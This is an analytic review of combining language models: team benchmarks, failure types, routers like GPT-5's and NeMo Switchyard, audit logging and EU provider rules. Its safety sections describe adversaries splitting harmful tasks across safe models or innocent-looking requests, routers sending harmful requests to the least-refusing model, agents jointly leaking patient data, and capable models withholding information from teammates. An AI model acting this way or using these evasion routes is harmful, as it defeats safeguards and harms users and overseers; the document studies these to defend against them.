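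This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 cases (eight models on two benchmarks). The published paper calls it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That caution is justified, because the first coefficient, 0.040, could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.074 and 0.155, which makes the crossing point uncertain. The second coefficient is statistically significant if every combination counts as separate evidence (p = 0.004), but not after allowing for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).

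The preprint describes the fading benefit as its most robust finding, but the coefficient that survives this stricter test shows only that teams score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher. That could be true whatever the size of the team benefit.

Some of the benchmarks don't fit the rule either. Decentralised teams beat a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse than one on command-line tasks, where it scored 34.4%. Whether a task can be divided seems to matter at least as much as how well one agent does it, but six benchmarks are too few to separate the two effects.

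The statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three later models on web research, it chose the hybrid team for each, but another team did better every time. The best team still raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%, although picking the best of four teams after seeing the results overstates these gains.

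### What this means for small models

The rule appears to favour combining small models because they often score below 45% on such tasks, but a low score shows only that there is room for improvement. A team of weak agents also has to divide the work, share findings and recognise mistakes, and a model that cannot do the task alone may be no better at these. In the controlled comparisons, discussion made small models less accurate, and groupthink may have been part of the reason.

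Formatting errors are a more basic obstacle. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a shared code base for testing multi-agent methods, examined the AgentVerse system running on a 14-billion-parameter model. Answers in the wrong format caused between 22% and 57% of its failures, depending on the test. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that small distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output, could solve mazes alone but fail almost completely when working in certain pairs.

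Using stronger models does not necessarily solve this. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a shared task where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information that the others needed. An explicit protocol for exchanging information roughly doubled the performance of models limited by a lack of skill, which suggests that builders using small models should specify what each message contains instead of letting the models converse freely.

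In web research experiments by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of the stronger model alone, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2.0 points higher. Among the mixed centralised teams, those with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did slightly better than those with the reverse arrangement (21% against 19% for one pair of OpenAI models, 42% against 37% for one pair from Anthropic). With 100 tasks per team, differences this small could be due to chance.

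None of the nine models was a small open model that could run on a laptop, so applying the 45% rule to such models is a guess. Repeating the financial and planning tasks with three models of about 8 billion parameters would test whether the rule holds for them.

### Sorting failures by type

Scores show that a team failed but not how. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did. Human experts read traces from seven popular systems, including the programming team ChatDev. They named the problems they saw and refined the definitions into a list of 14 failure types. A language model then used the list to label a larger collection of traces.

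The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where *a* is the share of labels on which people agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94% of labels.

The table gives the shares of failures found across 1,642 traces. The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all the failures found, not of the traces.

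| Category | Share | Types, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7), not knowing when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task (11.8), losing the conversation history (2.8), disobeying the role (1.5) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8), restarting the conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent (1.9), withholding information (0.9) |
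| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1), checking too little or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

Several of the most common types of failure can also occur in a single agent, which can repeat a step or act against its own reasoning. The shares therefore do not measure how many failures came from combining agents. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is better suited to that question because it includes a comparison with a single agent.

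The share of failures of each type also depends on the systems studied and the list of types used. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only about 81% of the detailed types. Sycophancy and poor sharing of information were among the types that took the most runs to find. An operator who reads a few dozen logs can therefore expect to find the main problems but miss some rare ones.

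### Why a label is not a cause

A labelled behavior did not necessarily make the run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents investigating faults and found that step repetition was frequent in both successful and failed runs (71% and 59% for Gemini 3 Flash). Some repetition is probably part of searching, so a builder who suppressed it because it is the most common label might make the system worse.

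Finding the cause is even harder when the system reports no error. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish this way, and model judges given the same final response and correct answer may disagree about what went wrong. High agreement among trained human coders shows that they apply the definitions consistently, but they could all agree on a label unrelated to the failure.

An experimenter has to change something in a run to test what caused a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes methods that replay a run with one step altered or insert a fault into a run. Results vary from run to run, so altered replays need to be compared with unaltered ones. If a failed run succeeds in 30% of plain replays and in 70% of replays with the suspect step corrected, the correction accounts for only 40 percentage points of the 70% success rate.

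Cemri and colleagues tried some repairs, such as clearer roles and a different organisation of the agents. These helped, but many failures remained. The results of these repairs are better evidence about causes than the labels are, though a change to the prompts can affect several types of failure at once. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports that data with known root causes remain extremely scarce.

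### Why safe members can form an unsafe system

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. Each stage did something reasonable with the text it received, but the later stages wrongly treated that text as already checked. Testing any one stage alone would not have revealed this mistake.

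Safety poses the same difficulty because many safety requirements apply to the whole system. Suppose a hospital uses two agents. The first can read patient records but cannot send anything outside the building, and the second can send email but cannot open records. Neither can leak patient information alone, but if the first passes a summary of a record to the second, the second can email it outside the hospital, even though both agents stay within their permissions.

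Developers test a model's refusals on requests written by people, but a model in a team may see only a subtask written by another model, without the purpose behind it. A router can also make the system less safe by sending harmful requests to the model that refuses least often. A single unsafe action may be enough to cause harm, and if each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of taking one during a job, the chance of at least one is 9.6%.

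Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that an adversary can combine models to complete harmful tasks that none of them would complete alone.

### Monitoring across requests

Most safeguards assess one request at a time, so they can miss a harmful purpose that is visible only across several. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for *stateful* defences, which keep a record of earlier requests and assess them together. Leading models consistently refuse the benchmark's tasks, which are too difficult for weaker open models. The researchers concluded that spreading a task over innocent-looking requests helps people misuse models, and that stateful defences are a promising countermeasure.

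Running such a defence in practice is harder than detecting misuse on a benchmark, because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 100 are misusing the service, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 misusers and about 10,000 other users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is a real case. The provider would have to review these accounts before acting, and store users' requests long enough to compare them.

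When a user sends requests to several providers, each provider sees only some of them. The providers may have no common way to recognise the same user, and privacy law or competition may prevent them from sharing logs. If a user runs an open model on a private computer, no provider sees those requests.

A model federation has an advantage for monitoring because the router's operator sees every query and can run the monitor at the router, while each model's owner sees only the queries sent to that model. The monitor should also check messages between members, since the text that reaches a member may look very different from the user's request. It still can't cover what the same user asks of other systems.

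### Drexler's case for bounded services

These problems bear on a long-running disagreement about whether many limited AI systems are safer than one general system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued for thinking about advanced AI as a collection of services, at a time when researchers often imagined it as a single agent pursuing its own goals. On this view, research and development produces AI systems that each perform some task. As developers automate more tasks, including the development of new services, the collection can become comprehensive, able to do anything a general agent could.

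In Sotala's (2020) summary, a service is a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translator could be far better than any human and still count as a service, because it finishes the translation and stops. People could then inspect or replace the parts and decide which tasks to start, without handing everything to one agent with long-term goals.

Some evidence on combined models supports using specialists. Specialists did well on financial analysis, which divides into separate tasks, and replacing the code expert in one mixture of experts did not harm its other skills. Permissions are also easier to limit for a model with one job.

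Two findings count against dividing work among bounded services. First, on software repair and planning, a single agent that could see the whole problem did better than any team, which gives builders a reason to assign more of the work to one agent. Second, limits on each service do not limit the whole system. If one service's output triggers the next, the system can keep running even though every call ends on time. This can happen without the system having a lasting goal: repeated steps and not knowing when to stop made up 28% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found. A system of bounded services therefore needs its own limits on time, spending and actions.

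### The warning about patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills and access, none of them general on its own. They call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. Safety research that tests one system at a time could miss AGI that appeared this way.

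*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes putting agents in controlled markets, or sandbox economies, with rules for transactions, records that auditors can inspect, reputations and human oversight. The more freely agents in such a market can deal with the ordinary economy, the more permeable the market is. For a hospital with three models on one server, a central log and firm limits on actions would serve much the same purpose. A market makes more sense when agents from many owners deal with one another, but getting everyone to join is also hardest in that case.

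So far there is little sign that groups of weak models develop general capability. The pairs of small models gained only a little, and the average team in Kim and colleagues' experiment did no better than one agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. The large gain in financial analysis shows that a group can far exceed its members on one kind of work, but not that it can do so in general.

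However, these experiments test the hypothesis only weakly. Kim and colleagues gave all the agents in a comparison the same tools and ran no more than nine at once, whereas Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with agents that have access to different things. One agent with a bank account and another with a laboratory booking could do together what neither could do alone, even if both ran on the same model. The argument for monitoring the whole system also doesn't depend on the group becoming generally intelligent, since the hospital's two agents could leak a record with ordinary skills.

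## Evidence from products and open-source routers in use

Most accounts of combined models in everyday use come from companies that build or sell them and so have an interest in favorable results. These accounts cover longer and messier work than exam questions do, but nearly all the systems they describe include at least one large model.

### The case for small models by default

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by NVIDIA researchers, argues that agents should use small models by default and call a large one only for general reasoning or open conversation. An agent repeatedly makes the same few kinds of call, such as reading a command or filling in the fields that another program needs. The agent's instructions already limit a large model to those jobs, so most of the model's other abilities go unused. A small model fine-tuned on a single output format might make fewer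 formatting mistakes than a large one.

The researchers estimated how many calls specialised small models could take over in three open-source agents.

| Agent | Purpose | Replaceable calls | Harder for small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with models in different jobs | 60% | Architecture, planning, debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% | Reasoning over several steps, long conversations |
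| Cradle | Operates programs through screenshots | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

These figures are judgements about what the calls involve. The researchers don't report running any of the agents with small models in place of large ones.

The saving from replacing calls with a small model also depends on how many tokens those calls use. If the small model costs a tenth as much per token and all calls are the same length, replacing 60% of them saves 54% of the bill. If the replaced calls are short and use only 20% of the tokens, the saving is 18%. Replacing calls can also add errors. In a job with 30 calls, 18 of them replaced, raising the chance of error by one percentage point on each replaced call would add at least one error to about one job in six.

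The paper responds to three objections. The first is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. The researchers reply that fine-tuning can close the gap on a narrow task, and that agents break problems into pieces simple enough for small models. That reply assumes the work divides well, which it did not in the Minecraft planning tests. The second objection is that a busy datacentre can run a large model so efficiently that small specialists lose their price advantage. The researchers concede that "the jury is still out" on this. The third is that the industry's head start with large models may keep it committed to them, which the researchers accept as a real possibility.

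NVIDIA promised to publish all critiques, but as of January 2026 its page for them held only one friendly letter, the reply to it and a notice about a backlog. The lack of hostile letters there is therefore weak evidence of what experts think. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also favours small models by default, but reserves large ones for safety-critical judgement and difficult reasoning.

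NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. The paper cites NVIDIA's small models as evidence of what such models can do, and the company's software as part of the answer to the cost objection. But NVIDIA also sells the processors that run large models in datacentres, so it stands to profit whether people use small or large models.

### Changing models during a task

In 2026 NVIDIA released NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that routes an agent's calls among models. It can switch models partway through a task, using information that wasn't available when the request arrived. NVIDIA describes two ways of doing this.

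- The *stage router* looks at recent tool activity. Severe errors, repeated unproductive work or long exploration move the next step to the stronger model. Steady editing, especially once the tests pass, moves it to the cheaper one.
- The *escalation router* starts every task on the cheaper model. Another model, the judge, reads each step and moves the task to the stronger model if it sees lasting difficulty.

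The escalation router works like a cascade spread over many steps, so the stronger model may have to start from the cheaper one's mistakes.

In its launch announcement, NVIDIA claims "frontier-level accuracy" at nearly one-third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone, citing internal benchmarks. LangChain, an NVIDIA partner that makes software for building agents, published a more detailed test on its site. *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026) reports results for 145 tasks, including customer support and investigating computer faults. The cheaper model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, well above the usual limit for a small model. After a judge gave two negative verdicts in a row, Opus took over for the rest of the task.

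| System | Tasks completed | Cost per run of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Escalation router | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

The router cut the cost by 74% but lost six points of accuracy, so this test doesn't support the claim of frontier-level accuracy. The router scored 2.3 points higher than the cheap model, Nemotron, did alone, but cost 4.2 times as much. Individual runs varied by about 2.7 points, and Tangedipalli and Singh say they cannot tell whether routing beat Nemotron.

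An operator with $3.00 to spend on a run could skip the judge and randomly assign about 21% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron. On average, that would complete about 79.5% of the tasks, half a percentage point less than the router did. The test therefore gives almost no evidence that the judge identified the tasks that needed Opus. A harder set of tasks might provide that evidence, since there was little room to improve on Nemotron's results in this one.

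Opus handled 7% of the calls but accounted for 68% of the spending, and the judge accounted for another 21%. Opus's share of the calls varied from 4.1% to 9.1% between runs with the same set-up, which made the cost range from $2.16 to $3.61. An operator should budget for the top of such a range.

Tangedipalli and Singh give a formula for the share of steps that must go to the cheaper model before routing saves any money:

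minimum share = judge's cost / (stronger model's cost − cheaper model's cost).

Here the judge breaks even if 0.64/(11.45 − 0.72), or about 6%, of the steps stay on the cheaper model. With two small models costing $1.44 and $0.72 per run, the same judge would break even only if 0.64/0.72, or about 89%, of the steps stayed on the cheaper one. An operator with several small models at similar prices needs a much cheaper judge, or simple rules like the stage router's.

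Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested the staged method with two large models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.7. According to NVIDIA, the pair scored 50.6% on Cognition's own coding benchmark, within 2.8 points of Opus 5 alone, at about 28% lower cost. NVIDIA's launch announcement lists ten partners and gives results for six, all of them savings or other gains. Only LangChain's entry includes a figure for lost accuracy. A partner whose trial went badly would have little reason to appear in the announcement.

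### From choosing a model to choosing a pattern

vLLM is open-source software for running language models. Its Semantic Router began in September 2025 as a classifier that used the subject of a query to choose between a fast answer and a slower one with more reasoning. In production the developers found that subject was not enough, as vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* recounts in July 2026. A query might contain private data, the cheapest model might be overloaded, or an agent might be in the middle of a session where a switch was unsafe.

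The developers therefore separated the evidence about a query from the rules that act on it.

1. Classifiers and simple checks produce *signals*, such as the subject, the language, the presence of personal data or an attempt to get past a model's refusals.
2. Rules combine the signals with "and", "or" and "not" to reach a decision.
3. The decision selects an algorithm, which picks the model.

A hospital could write a rule that sends medical queries that contain personal data only to models on its premises. If such a query went to an outside provider, an investigator could check whether the rule was wrong or one of the signals it uses was. Even if the rule is correct, a detector that misses 5% of the queries that contain personal data may let those queries go to an outside provider.

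Since June 2026 the router has also been able to choose how models work together. It can use one model, try a cascade, have several models answer in parallel and combine their answers, or run a workflow with fixed limits. The application calls a single model name and gets back one ordinary response.

The developers acknowledge that a system that makes more calls may score higher only because it uses more computation. They propose comparing each combination with the best fixed model at equal computation, and publishing the cases where combining doesn't help. Their July account contains no such comparison. It reports more than 300,000 downloads of the project's models, which is evidence of interest but not of better answers.

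### The GPT-5 router

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call it "a single auto-switching system". Fortune (2025) reported that a router chose among several models, including a fast main model, a slower reasoning model, and "mini" versions of both.

Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5's router was out of action for part of its first day and that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". In the fuller statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting when the router switches models and would make it clearer which model was answering.

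These are large commercial models, so their accuracy is not evidence of how accurate a group of small ones would be, but the same fault could happen in a system of any size. If a hospital's router broke and sent every query to the general-purpose model, staff would still get fluent answers, with no error message. Counting how often each model answers would reveal the problem quickly. If 20% of queries normally go to the medical model, the chance that none of 30 unrelated queries goes there is about 0.1%, so an alarm could go off after 30 queries in a row have gone elsewhere.

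OpenAI gradually gave users more choice over which model answered. It soon added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings and, according to The Decoder, a label showing which model wrote each answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 the company stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan to a reasoning model. According to a 2026 OpenAI help page, the fast setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer moves complex requests to a higher level of reasoning either. These changes don't prove that the router chose badly, since cost and users' preferences could also explain them.

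### Switching for safety

According to the same help page, ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI announced this use of the router in September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its own tests.

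Some users objected when they noticed the switches. In a statement quoted by Willison, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the router handled each message separately, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

On 3 October OpenAI's router began sending such conversations to the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, for a quicker response. OpenAI had retrained that model and reported that it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. The safest model for one kind of query can therefore change within weeks, so an operator has to repeat the comparison whenever it updates a model.

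None of these statements includes the share of distressed users the router missed or the share of ordinary conversations it switched by mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the switch adds. In a system of small models, the design could work only if at least one model handled conversations with distressed users well and the detector worked in every language the system served. A hospital might have to switch these conversations to a person instead of another model.

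### What to record

ChatGPT also changes models for reasons unrelated to the query. According to a mid-2026 OpenAI help page, Plus and Go users could send 160 messages every three hours before chats moved to a mini model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. A model's settings can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally shortened GPT-5.2's extended thinking time, and it restored the earlier setting on 4 February.

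Someone investigating a bad answer therefore needs to know more than which model gave it. Switchyard's server records the selected model, the reason for the choice, the number of tokens, the delay and the outcome of each call. These records help, but NVIDIA's list doesn't include the text that each model received. If one model left a patient's allergy out of a summary and the medical model then recommended the wrong drug, the log would show a sensible choice of model and a successful call, but not the missing allergy.

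| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact version and settings of every model, including the router | Whether something changed under the same name |
| Signals, scores, thresholds and the rule applied | Whether the router misread the query or followed a bad rule |
| Usage limits, faults and models that were unavailable | Whether the router chose the model or had to fall back on it |
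| The full text each member received and returned | Whether information was lost or altered on the way |
| Tool calls and their results, in order | What had already happened before a switch |

If a language model made the routing decision, its written explanation may not describe the real cause, so the operator should also keep the scores and inputs.

vLLM's developers propose a similar record. A "resolution lock" would fix the versions of the models, software and hardware, and a "run record" would link every decision and call to that lock. Identical outputs would still not be certain when a member runs on another company's servers. An operator that runs small open models itself has an advantage here, because it can keep the exact weights and run the same input again.

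Full logs also create a store of sensitive text. The NVIDIA position paper proposes reusing the logs to fine-tune specialist models, so it recommends encrypting them, restricting access by role and removing identifying details. Its plan would not log calls in which a model talks directly to the user, but an investigator would need those too.

### Who counts as the provider

EU law also treats modifying a model differently from using it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change is significant. As an indicative threshold, the modification must take more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The company's duties as a provider then cover only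 the modification.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that limit. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on another 50 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹, or about 0.3% of that. A router doesn't change the weights of its member models, so by this test its operator doesn't become the provider of any of them. The operator may still have duties for the system as a whole, particularly in medicine.

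Joined experts are harder to classify. FlexOlmo's seven owners each trained on 5% as many tokens as the public model, or 35% in total. Token counts are only a rough guide to computation, but they show how contributions that are each well below a third could together exceed it. Owners who plan to join their experts should agree in advance who will document the result.

### Adding a control group

OpenAI changed the models, the router and the menu in the same launch, so users' praise and complaints can't show what the router contributed. A company may also never notice failures that look like ordinary answers, and it rarely has to publish the failures it does find.

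An operator can get better evidence by sending a random share of queries to the best single model and having people grade both sets of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The operator would need about 5,000 graded tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 2.3-point difference between Switchyard's router and Nemotron alone. A hospital that split 200 queries a day evenly between the two systems would take 50 days to collect that many.
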